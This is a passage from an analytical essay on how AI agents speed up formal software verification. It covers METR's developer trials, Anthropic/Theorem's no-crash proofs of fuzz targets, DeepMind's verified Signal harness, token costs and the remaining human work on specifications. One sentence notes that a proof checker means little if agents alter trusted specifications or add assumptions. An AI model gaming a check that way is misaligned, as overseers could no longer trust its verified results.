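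The comparisons for FrodoKEM and the compiler step use time that people actually spent, which is better than a guess. But the FrodoKEM comparison sets a junior developer's entire working time against the hours someone else spent supervising an agent, and Philipp calls it illustrative only. In the compiler case, the human experts had to work out how to prove their step, and Claude could then follow their argument. A fair comparison would use the time those experts would have needed to adapt their own proof, probably much less than several months.

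Several of the other projects had a similar advantage. *lf-lean* translated statements that already existed in Rocq, and part of *Proofs Promptly* was moving finished proofs. Sergey had no earlier proof of the same theorem but used a standard technique from the 1990s, which Claude could have learned from many published examples. When Sergey tried to formalize a result that used an unusual technique, a week of work with Claude produced nothing usable. This was only one attempt, but it suggests that the largest speedups may not carry over to proofs that need a new idea.

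We know about that failure only because Sergey mentioned it in a post about a success. People are less likely to write up a project that failed, so the published cases probably overstate the average saving. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose agents make successful projects *s* times as fast, a fraction *f* of attempts fail, and each failure uses as much human time as a success before people do the work by hand. The overall speedup is then

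1 / (1/*s* + *f*)

With *s* = 5 and no failures, the speedup is 5. If one attempt in ten fails, it falls to 3.3, and if half fail, it falls to 1.4. A speedup of 350 would drop below 10 if one attempt in ten failed. Real failures may waste less time than this, since people can stop early or reuse part of the work, but nobody has published a failure rate for whole projects.

### What METR's trials show about self-estimates

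Most of the remaining evidence depends on experts' ability to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. METR, an independent AI evaluator, tested this kind of judgment for ordinary programming. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but according to Willison's summary of the trial, the developers thought afterward that AI had reduced their time by about 20%.

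If someone takes 1.19 hours with AI on a task that takes one hour by hand, and believes that AI cut the time by 20%, they must think the task would have taken about 1.49 hours by hand. That estimate is about 1.5 times too high. Correcting for an error of this size would reduce Sergey's estimate of five to six months by hand to between three and four, and the speedup from about 4 to about 2.5. Sergey would still have saved time, but the same correction would easily eliminate a small saving such as Galois might have claimed.

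Estimates for long proofs could be further off than those of the METR developers, who were judging tasks they had just done, most of which took no more than a few hours. They could also understate the speedup if, as Klein and colleagues expect, teams underestimate the labor of unfamiliar proofs. The five-to-six-month estimate is more credible than most because Sergey had done several such proofs by hand. A speedup of a few times is therefore plausible for an expert using a familiar technique, but the evidence for a speedup of hundreds of times is poor.

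The slowdown that METR measured in 2025 is weak evidence about newer tools. METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with more developers. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who declined probably benefit most from AI, so the true speedup is likely higher.

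None of the proof projects was a controlled trial, and there may be no such trial of proof work yet. Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, studied how experts write proofs in F\* and Verus, but they aimed to understand the process rather than to compare work with and without agents. A trial could follow METR's design by giving experts a set of proof tasks and randomly choosing the ones on which they may use an agent. It would need to use whole verification tasks rather than single lemmas, and to count the time spent on failed attempts, reviewing specifications and setting up the agent. Recruiting experts could be as difficult as it was for METR, since some may not want to work without an agent. Sergey, for example, hopes never to have to do such proofs by hand again.

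## Proofs of compiled code written almost wholly by AI in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies used agents to verify software that other people had written, in the compiled form that a processor runs. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind *lf-lean*, had produced about 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for these libraries, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified a program built on the code of Signal, the encrypted messaging app.

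### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The 123 libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly varied inputs and watching for crashes. Someone first has to write a fuzz target, a short function that passes each input to the library. The made-up target below reads a format whose first byte gives the length of the name that follows.

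```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  uint8_t name[16];
  if (size < 1) return 0;
  size_t n = data[0];
  if (n > 16) return 0;
  memcpy(name, data + 1, n);
  return 0;
}
```

Here `data` is the input and `size` is its length in bytes. The code has room for 16 bytes, so it rejects longer names and copies the others. A real target would call the library instead of doing the work itself.

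A fuzz target already implies a weak specification, that the function returns without crashing whatever the input. A fuzzer checks this only for the inputs it tries. Anthropic and Theorem turned it into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. As described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is roughly this:

for every input *x* under 64 MB, the compiled program, run on *x*, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

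Memory-safety errors need to be mentioned separately from crashes because a program that reads a few bytes past the end of an array often keeps running without any visible error. Assertions are checks that programmers write into the code, for instance that a document is unchanged after the library saves it and reads it back. If a target contains assertions, the theorem covers them as well as crashes.

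A proof can cover every possible input under 64 MB by using an invariant for each loop. No fuzzer could try them all, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, a small proof-checking program, verified them.

This approach also removed most of the work of writing specifications. People would have had to understand all 123 libraries to specify what each should do. Instead, Anthropic and Theorem could use one form of theorem throughout, because the people who wrote the libraries' 239 fuzz targets had already decided which functions to call and what to check.

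### What happens when the code has a bug

The made-up target has a bug. If the input is a single byte with the value 5, then `size` is 1 and `n` is 5, and the program copies five bytes that are not part of the input. In a proof, this bug appears at the call to `memcpy`, where the agent has to prove

*n* ≤ *size* − 1

from the facts that *size* ≥ 1 and *n* ≤ 16. This doesn't follow. An agent might first suspect that it has overlooked a fact established earlier in the program, but no such fact exists, and the values 1 and 5 are a counterexample. The code has to change. If the second check becomes `if (n > 16 || n > size - 1)`, the program rejects the bad input and the proof goes through.

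Claude patched the bugs it found during the work. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that there were several hundred, all missed by fuzzing. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic. The fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz tests the same libraries, so this is good evidence that the theorems are worth proving. Fuzzers tend to miss bugs that only an unlikely combination of values triggers, whereas a proof cannot be completed while one remains.

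When Claude patches a library, the theorem covers only the patched version, so users have no guarantee until the library's maintainers accept the fix and users install it. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, and parts of the trusted base that were not public before. Because Claude could not prove some targets, the 239 theorems are the successes among a larger number of attempts. Other researchers already use the published proofs. *Pre-QED* (2026), a November paper about specifying the environment a program runs in, draws on them and offers its own verification harnesses as challenges.

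### Why the proofs are about machine code

Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V, an openly documented type of processor with a small, regular instruction set. A proof about machine code needs a formal definition of every instruction the program uses. The basic RISC-V set has only a few dozen instructions, so its definition is much smaller than a formal definition of C.

The security company Zellic chose to verify machine code for similar reasons. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that a proof about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, and that the same method works for any programming language, including handwritten assembly. OpenNET thinks the main advantage is that nobody has to do what the Everest team did and rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification.

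Another way to get correct machine code, according to research notes from zkSecurity, is to verify the C source and then compile it with CompCert. That would allow shorter proofs, but it works only for C, and developers must use CompCert instead of their usual compiler.

Machine-code proofs are long because they must cover details that a programming language hides. One of zkSecurity's examples adds two 256-bit numbers on a stack. The specification requires the result to equal *a* + *b* as 256-bit numbers, and the stack pointer to move from *sp* to *sp* + 32, which removes one 32-byte number from the stack. The Lean proof takes another 20 lines. A 64-bit processor has to add such numbers in four pieces, carrying from each piece to the next, and the proof has to follow every step. According to OpenNET, the binaries in Anthropic's project have around 18,000 instructions. Few people would attempt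 a proof of that size by hand at this level of detail. The seL4 team proved its C code correct and left the comparison with the machine code to SMT solvers, and even that comparison took about two person-years.

### What the 239 theorems leave out

The theorems are about a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and its own built-in copy of the C library, running on a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover programs with several threads, where one thread could change data while another is using it. They also assume that Linux behaves as modeled when the program reads its input or asks for memory. OpenNET lists faulty hardware among the remaining risks.

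Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, when the program starts. Leip quotes Anthropic as acknowledging this. The theorems therefore cover different machine code from what most people run, though it is compiled from the same source. Most bugs in the source would appear in both versions, but some would not. For example, the C type `char` normally holds numbers from 0 to 255 on RISC-V and from −128 to 127 on x86. If a program uses a `char` to look up an entry in a table of 256, the byte 200 selects entry 200 on RISC-V, but on x86 it counts as −56 and the program reads memory before the start of the table. A valid proof of the RISC-V code would not rule out this bug on x86.

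The theorems also don't cover functions that the fuzz targets never call, and they mostly don't cover whether the results are right. An image library that returned a black picture for every file would still satisfy the theorems, unless an assertion in the target ruled it out.

Two smaller parts of the same project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, the compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it behaves like CPython, the standard interpreter. CPython has no official formal definition, so such a proof must rely on someone's formal description, which could be wrong. To guard against this, the project also tested both interpreters on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. They agreed on 99.95% of them, and OpenNET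 reports that the remaining differences, about 850, were known edge cases.

### Zellic's proof for x86

In mid-September 2026, Zellic and its partner V12 began building a similar framework for x86 and glibc, using frontier models guided by human experts. By the end of October, they had a Lean proof covering an x86 program's execution from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

Leip gives figures for how much harder this is than RISC-V. Before a C program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One function it calls is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The RISC-V version in musl has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. On the processor Zellic chose, glibc uses a version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps, which gains speed by comparing many characters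 at once.

Zellic's theorem has narrow conditions, including one particular model of processor and the assumption that Linux never refuses a request for memory. The program still has a single thread and its own copy of glibc, so the proof doesn't cover the way most programs load the library. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but it allows a crash before that point. Zellic has shown that the method works for one program on x86, but has yet to show that it works for a hundred libraries.

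### AlphaProof Code and Signal

A program that never crashes can still leak a secret. Google DeepMind set its AlphaProof Code agents to prove a harder kind of property than the absence of crashes. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team wrote a small command-line program, or harness, that uses libsignal, Signal's reference implementation, to start a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proofs apply to this program after it is compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that most phones use.

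Signal's protocol has two main parts. In the opening handshake, PQXDH, two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys during the conversation. In a much simplified form, each new key is

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ)

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and *s*ᵢ is a new secret that the two phones have just agreed on. Someone who steals *k*₅ can't work backward to *k*₄, so earlier messages stay secret. This property is forward secrecy. The thief also can't compute *k*₆ without knowing *s*₅, so later messages become secret again, which is post-compromise security. A programmer could ruin both parts of this design with a small mistake, for instance by using a predictable value for *s*ᵢ. That is a reason to verify the program as well as the protocol.

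DeepMind's team modeled attackers in two standard ways. In a computational model, the attacker may be any program that runs in a feasible amount of time, and the theorem shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking a component assumed to be secure, such as the encryption algorithm. The team used this model to prove confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. In a symbolic model, which is simpler and more idealized, encryption is perfect and the attacker can only apply a fixed list of rules, such as decrypting a message with a key already in hand. The team proved protection against future quantum computers only in this model, and only for the secrecy of the handshake.

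The theorems leave out libsignal's key generation, so they would still hold if a faulty random number generator produced keys that anyone could guess.

### Who wrote what, and how the team checked it

People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the security specifications and a formal definition of AArch64 instructions. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove that the compiled code meets those specifications, or about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. Lean's kernel checked each proof.

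As in TLAPS-Bench, this check means little if the agents can change the trusted lines or add assumptions. DeepMind's agents also marked about 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

The team tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into the program. The agents then produced machine-checked proofs that each faulty version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. These proofs show that the specification is strong enough to exclude those two bugs, whereas a failure to prove the theorems might only have meant that the agents weren't good enough. Two known bugs are a small sample, though, and the test covered only the symbolic theorems, not the computational ones.

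*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, DeepMind's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the proof at "over three million lines", less than half of the 6.5 million that EconoTimes takes from the team's paper. The smaller number may count only part of the work, such as the proofs about machine instructions but not those about the protocol, or it may date from an earlier stage. Both explanations are guesses. The difference matters less than it once would have, because lines of proof no longer measure labor.

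### Why the proof-to-code ratio no longer measures labor

cJSON, a small C library for reading and writing the JSON data format, is the clearest example. According to a Chinese repost of Anthropic's results, the proof for cJSON covers 391 lines of C and has about 630,000 lines, only a tenth of which are about cJSON itself. These are secondhand figures, but they are close to OpenNET's figure of about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions. The whole library is several times longer than 391 lines, so that number probably covers only the code that the fuzz target uses.

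The ratio of proof to code is then about 1,600, compared with 23 for seL4. Counting only the tenth of the proof that concerns cJSON, the ratio is still about 160. At the seL4 team's pace of 44 lines a day, one person would need 65 years to write the proof for this small library, and all 180 million lines would take more than 18,000 person-years.

Anthropic says the entire project took a few weeks, and its page names 15 people. If all of them had worked on it full-time for four weeks, the total would be 60 person-weeks, or about 1.2 person-years, for 239 programs. The true figure could be lower, since some of them probably had other work, or higher, if "a few weeks" leaves out earlier work on the tools and the RISC-V model. In either case, it would be far below 18,000.

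Much of the length comes from verifying compiled binaries. Each binary contains startup code and parts of the C library along with the code under test, and this extra code presumably accounts for most of the other nine tenths of the cJSON proof. Machine code also takes more steps than C to do the same work. People have a reason to keep proofs short, because they have to type them, but little pushes a model toward a short argument when a long one also passes the checker.

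Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues that once the statement of a theorem is right, the contents of its proof hardly matter, as long as a proof exists. Langley makes two exceptions. People need well-organized proofs if they are going to repair them when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory. Langley expects the first problem to shrink if models do the repairs. The second is a computing problem, and a high ratio of proof to code now mostly reflects computing too. A team that got Claude to write proofs half as long would save tokens and checking time, but hardly any of the team's own working time.

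### How the human time compares with seL4

The Signal work took four weeks, and the team reportedly had five people. That makes 20 person-weeks, or about 0.4 person-years.

| | seL4 (2009) | Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | AlphaProof Code (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Functional correctness | Normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Secrecy and authenticity of messages, including after a theft of keys |
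| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 239 RISC-V programs, often around 18,000 instructions each | One AArch64 program |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
| Human time | 11 person-years, or 20.5 with tools and specifications | A few weeks for up to 15 named people | About 0.4 person-years |

Taken at face value, the Signal proof took about one twenty-fifth of seL4's 11 person-years, or about one fiftieth of the 20.5. The smaller saving is the better one to quote, because DeepMind's four weeks probably don't include the time spent developing AlphaProof Code. The same problem arose with *lf-lean*. If preparing the agents and the definition of AArch64 had taken five person-years, for example, the total would be about a quarter of seL4's 20.5.

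The properties are also too different for the ratio to mean much. Anthropic's theorems are much weaker than functional correctness, which rules out crashes and much else. They also don't require invariants that every kernel operation must preserve, the kind that made verifying seL4 so laborious. A fuzz target starts from a clean state, handles one input and exits, so its proof needs invariants only for that run.

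seL4's later security proofs are a closer comparison for Signal than seL4's correctness proof. The proofs of integrity and confidentiality together took 48 person-months, about ten times as long as the reported 20 person-weeks. But the seL4 team could build on a finished proof of functional correctness, which DeepMind's agents did not have for libsignal. Cryptographic protocols are also hard to verify by hand. The Everest team worked for ten years and never finished its proof of the handshake for secure web connections, though that protocol is more complicated than Signal's.

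Some of the differences make the new results more impressive than they appear in the table. The seL4 team designed its kernel for verification and avoided troublesome features of C. The developers of the 123 libraries wrote ordinary code, and Claude had to work with the compiled code as it was. Both AI projects also proved their theorems about machine code from the start.

A more informative comparison would be between seL4 and an AI-written proof that another kernel is functionally correct. The verification of xv6 comes closest, but its two researchers did not publish how many hours they spent on it themselves.

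## What the computing costs and how fast the price is falling

When agents write the proofs, a team pays for tokens and processor time in place of some wages. Xu and colleagues estimated that this computing would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million for seL4. They multiplied $12.60, the average price per problem for an agent called AxProverBase, by seL4's 70,000 proof goals for the low figure and by the 140,000 goals in the project's entire history for the high one.

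For comparison, if a verification expert costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, the 11 person-years spent on proofs about the kernel would cost $2.2 million, and the agent would save between a fifth and three fifths of that. The seL4 team's papers imply a yearly cost of between $140,000 and $240,000 per person.

The saving could be larger, because the 11 person-years were spent on the 2009 proof, while the 70,000 goals presumably come from today's repository, which is at least five times as long. If only a fifth of the goals belong to the 2009 proof, the agent would cost between $180,000 and $350,000, or 8% to 16% of the wages. Both the original estimate and this lower one cover only proving goals that people have already stated.

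### What one goal costs

The $12.60 is an average over several benchmarks, mostly of mathematics. On one of them, PutnamBench, which is drawn from a university mathematics competition, AxProverBase proved only 54% of the problems. Xu and colleagues also give prices for other agents, including their own, AoA. They tested AoA on NTP4VC-Pearl, a set of goals that a verification tool generated from small programs.

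| Agent | Problems | Price per problem | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxProverBase | Several benchmarks | $12.60 | 54% on PutnamBench |
| Aleph | PutnamBench | $68 | 99.4% |
| Numina Lean Agent | 2025 Putnam competition | Budget of about $50, up to $1,000 for the hardest | |
| Archon | Research-level mathematics | $975 | |
| AoA with GPT-5.5 | All of NTP4VC-Pearl | $3.90 | 89.2% |
| AoA with Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 problems from NTP4VC-Pearl | $10.60 | 92% |
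| Amazon's Isabelle agent with GPT-5.5 | The same 50 problems | $12.70 | 38% |

At AoA's price of $3.90, proving seL4's goals would cost between $270,000 and $550,000, less than a third of the original estimate. But the prices for AoA and Amazon's agent are averages over the problems they solved, so they leave out the money spent on failed attempts. If AoA also failed on 11% of seL4's goals, people would still have to prove more than 7,000 of the 70,000 themselves.

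Hard goals can account for most of the computing cost, just as they account for most of the human labor. AoA and Amazon's agent attempted the same 31 problems with Opus 4.8. The 15 that both solved cost AoA $3.60 each. AoA also solved 14 that Amazon's agent could not, and these cost about $25 each, judging from the averages, or seven times as much. Similarly, if 1% of seL4's 70,000 goals cost as much as Archon's research problems, those 700 goals would add $680,000. An average price from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a whole project, which depends on how many hard goals it has.

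### Why the agent's design changes the price

Most proof agents edit a proof as a text file. After each change, the agent gets the error messages from the prover, finds the line number, reads the text around that line and checks which goals remain. Each step sends the whole conversation to the model again, so whoever runs the agent pays for the same text repeatedly.

AoA stores the proof as a tree instead. Suppose the agent has to prove that inserting a number into a search tree adds that number and loses no others, and it begins with induction on the search tree. The reply already contains the two new goals, one for an empty tree and one for a tree with two branches, each with a label that the agent can use to fill in that goal's proof. Changing one goal's proof doesn't change the labels of the others. On the program-verification problems that both agents solved with Opus 4.8, AoA made an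 average of 37 requests per problem and Amazon's agent made 239.

Some of the difference in price comes from caching, in which the provider charges less for text that it has recently processed. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as Opus 4.8. On one set of mathematics problems, Amazon's agent used an average of 3.30 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens without caching, which cost

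3.30 × $5 + 0.04 × $25 = $17.50

per problem. Xu and colleagues recalculated this as if the agent had cached as large a share of its input as AoA did, or 2.87 million tokens. Their result fits a cached price of $0.50 per million:

0.43 × $5 + 2.87 × $0.50 + 0.04 × $25 ≈ $4.60

AoA cost about $1. Caching alone would have cut the cost of Amazon's agent by a factor of nearly four, and AoA's design cut the cost by a further factor of 4.7. On the program-verification problems, the design cut the cost by a factor of 2.3 with Opus 4.8 and 2.9 with GPT-5.5.

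Subscriptions can reduce the cost further. Xu and colleagues ran AoA with Claude on $600 of subscriptions, while running Amazon's agent on 31 problems cost more than $1,500 at list price. Providers choose to offer these discounts and could withdraw them from customers who run agents around the clock.

### What it costs to run the checker

Agents also need ordinary computers to run the proof checker. Xu and colleagues gave each run 16 processor cores. On the program-verification problems that both agents solved with Opus 4.8, AoA took an average of 18 minutes, so each proof reserved an average of 4.8 core-hours. If a core-hour costs five cents, that comes to 24 cents, compared with $3.60 for the model. The cores were probably idle for much of that time while the model ran, so the proof checker itself needed fewer core-hours.

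Memory can be a tighter limit than processor time. *libshrincs* (2026), a post about a C library with a machine-checked security proof, reports that 64 GB of memory was often enough to run Rocq for only one agent at a time. One of the larger files took about 85 seconds to compile, so the developer used a tool that let the model check individual steps in seconds.

### A comparison from mathematics

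Mathematicians face a similar choice between wages and computing when they turn a written proof into one that a computer can check. When OpenAI announced a proof that settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, it also published a version in Lean. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares the 17 hours that OpenAI took to verify the proof in Lean with a rough estimate of the work by hand. The estimate starts from a rule of thumb from 2005 that a page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week. Cook assumes that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long, and the paper has 166 pages:

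166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

This is about 7,800 times as long as 17 hours, a ratio Cook rounds to four orders of magnitude. But the larger figure is the total time people worked, while the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which any number of agents may have been running.

Comparing costs gives a much smaller factor. At 1,760 working hours a year, 132,800 hours is 75 person-years, or about $15 million at $200,000 a year. A reader commenting on Cook's post put the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source. If that is right, AI made the work about 8 to 15 times cheaper. The result also depends on Cook's guess that a research page takes 20 times as long as a textbook page. If it takes only five times as long, the work would cost $3.8 million by hand, and AI would have made it two to four times cheaper.

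Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Anthropic used Claude to translate the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. That is about two hours per page, compared with six minutes per page for Navier-Stokes. We can't tell which project was cheaper without knowing how much computing each used.

### How quickly the cost is falling

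The best evidence of a trend comes from the project in which Anthropic and Theorem verified 239 compiled programs. The figures below, including Theorem's forecasts, are secondhand. They come from the same Chinese repost of Anthropic's results as the cJSON line counts.

Many of the proofs took more than 100 million tokens. The price of that many tokens depends on how many are cached. They would cost about $150 with the mix that AoA used on program-verification problems with Opus 4.8, and about $390 with the mix that Amazon's agent used, which had less caching. If the average was 100 million, the tokens for all 239 programs would cost between $35,000 and $92,000 at these rates. The project's human time would cost $240,000, based on the earlier estimate of 1.2 person-years. So human time may have cost more than the tokens even in this project, where agents wrote all the proofs.

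Anthropic and Theorem measured three kinds of improvement:

- Opus 5.5 needed about 40% fewer tokens than Opus 5 for half of a set of 36 small tasks.
- Sharing work saved 17%.
- Across seven models released from May to September 2026, the speed of verification doubled about every two months.

The first two savings, one from a new model and one from a change in how the work is organized, together halve the number of tokens if they are independent, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. But the 40% saving applies to only half of the small tasks, and large proofs may not show the same gain. The saving in money also depends on the price per token, which did not change between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

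The doubling of speed is harder to convert into money because the savings depend on how the time was cut. Halving the time halves the cost if the model needs half as many tokens, but it saves nothing if the team runs twice as many agents. Some speed costs extra, such as Opus 5's faster mode, which is twice the normal price.

### Theorem's forecast and how much it depends on the trend

Theorem estimates that verifying OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, would cost about $220,000, a little more than the $200,000 annual cost of one expert. It also forecasts that by the end of 2027, about $134 million would be enough to verify 95% of the machine code in Nix, a very large collection of open-source software packages. That sum would pay for 670 person-years of expert work.

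If the cost halves every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *C*₀ is the cost today. There were about 14 months between Anthropic's October article and the end of 2027. With *d* = 2, that is seven halvings, or a factor of 128. Suppose that Theorem's forecast assumes this rate for the whole period. The cost in October 2026 would then have been 128 times $134 million, or about $17 billion. Starting from there, slower rates give very different results:

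| Cost halves every | Reduction over 14 months | Cost at the end of 2027 | When the cost reaches $134 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128 times | $134 million | End of 2027 |
| 4 months | 11 times | $1.5 billion | Early 2029 |
| 6 months | 5 times | $3.4 billion | Spring 2030 |
| Never | None | $17 billion | Never |

A government or a group of large companies could pay for the whole collection at $134 million, but at $3.4 billion they would more likely pay for only the most important packages.

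The data cover too short a period to choose between these rates with much confidence. May and September are four months apart, so doubling every two months means that speed rose about fourfold. The forecast covers a period 3.5 times as long, so it raises the measured gain to the power of 3.5. A gain of 4 gives 128, but a gain of 3 gives 47 and a gain of 5 gives 280. A modest error in comparing the May and September models could therefore more than double the forecast or cut it by more than half. Seven models in five months are good evidence that verification became much faster during 2026, and they might support a forecast for the next few months, but they can't show that the same rate will last through 2027.

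Some costs may not fall as models get cheaper. Running the checker made up at most 6% of the bill for AoA. If it makes up 6% and that cost stays the same, making the model 128 times cheaper reduces the total only about 14 times. Shorter proofs or faster checkers would lower the checking cost, but those are separate improvements. The cost per package may also rise as the work moves from small libraries to large multithreaded programs.

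Theorem sells verification and Anthropic sells the tokens, so both companies benefit if others believe that verifying most software will soon be affordable. Theorem has raised $6 million from investors, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, and its customers already include AI research labs. The forecast may still be right, and a team could test it cheaply by having each new model prove the same set of programs and recording the total cost, including failed attempts and checking. If the price halves every two months, a proof that cost $10,000 in October 2026 should cost about $1,250 by the end of April 2027. If it halves every six months, the proof would still cost $5,000.

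## The human work that cheap proofs leave

Theorem forecasts falling prices for proofs, but people also have to decide what to prove, model the machine, review the specification and keep all of it up to date. seL4's labor figures show how much this work limits the saving. The table gives the person-years the project would have taken if the kernel proofs had required a hundredth of the labor and nothing else had changed.

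| Task | Actual | Proof 100 times cheaper | The same, with the tools already built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the kernel | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Specifications | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tools and libraries | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Proofs about the kernel | 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.8 |

Total labor falls only by a factor of 1.9. A team that already had the tools would have needed 13.7 person-years by hand, and its labor would fall by a factor of 4.9. That factor would be 5.7 without the half person-year for specifications, because even a small task matters once the proof takes almost no labor.

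In general, if proof takes a fraction *f* of the labor and becomes *s* times cheaper, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times cheaper. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. However large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − *f*). For seL4 that limit is 1.94, or 5.1 with the tools already built, so it would hardly matter whether proofs became a hundred or a thousand times cheaper.

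Agents also write code and tools. If they had also cut the labor for the kernel and the tools to a tenth, the total would be 1.7 person-years, a thirteenth of the original. Specifications, which took 2% of the actual labor, would then take almost 30%.

Some of the 11 person-years also went into decisions that a faster prover would not remove. For each of the roughly 500 changes to the specifications during the design proof, somebody had to work out whether the design was wrong or just awkward to verify.

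### Deciding what to prove and modeling the machine

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the software verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. One of their examples is a queue that several threads use to pass items to one another. Before proving it correct, someone has to decide whether the theorem should cover memory safety, the order in which items come out, or the absence of locks. They also have to decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations another thread can interrupt. Each choice leads to a different theorem, and a checker will accept a valid proof of any of them.

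A formal model of existing code can also be wrong. In SysMoBench, a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus describe, Claude had to model in TLA+ how the etcd database keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying protocol. That description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. A formal model of ZooKeeper kept old votes that the real program overwrites. Frontier AI models scored close to 100% for correct TLA+ syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

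Tolmach and Klaus prefer to translate code into a model mechanically, because fixing a mistake in a translation rule fixes it everywhere. It takes less work to check the model by running it and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results, though this can't prove that they always agree.

Proofs about compiled code need fewer models, but Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles also doubts that some software can have a complete specification. A database has a fairly precise definition of correct behavior, but what counts as correct for a user interface depends partly on taste.

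Sharing models would save much of this work, but teams can rarely do it. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* criticizes the field for having dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, memory and concurrency. The last column of the table therefore applies only to teams that use the same language, proof assistant and framework as an earlier project. Galois wants the field to agree on one extensible definition for each major language and thinks AI makes this possible sooner. If that happens, many more projects could expect the larger saving.

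### Failures in verified software

lean-zip, the compression library that agents wrote and verified in Lean, shows what can go wrong outside a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which Claude spent a weekend looking for bugs in a copy of the library. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on learning that the code was verified. In 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it.

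One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates *n* + 24. A 64-bit number wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read up to *n* bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by listing an enormous size for its contents. The runtime was an unverified part of the trusted base, and the bug affected every version of Lean released up to then.

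The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives. The code accepted a file's stated size of several exabytes without checking it, requested that much memory and crashed. There are no theorems about this code in lean-zip, so the bug was not a failure of the trusted base.

The specification itself was wrong in libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust by the company Cryspen. Symbolic Software, a security firm, examined Cryspen's F\* specification of ML-KEM, one of the two algorithms that Apple verified. One step of ML-KEM expands a *d*-bit number *y* by multiplying it by 3329/2^*d* and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, the specification should add half the divisor before dividing and discarding the remainder:

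⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

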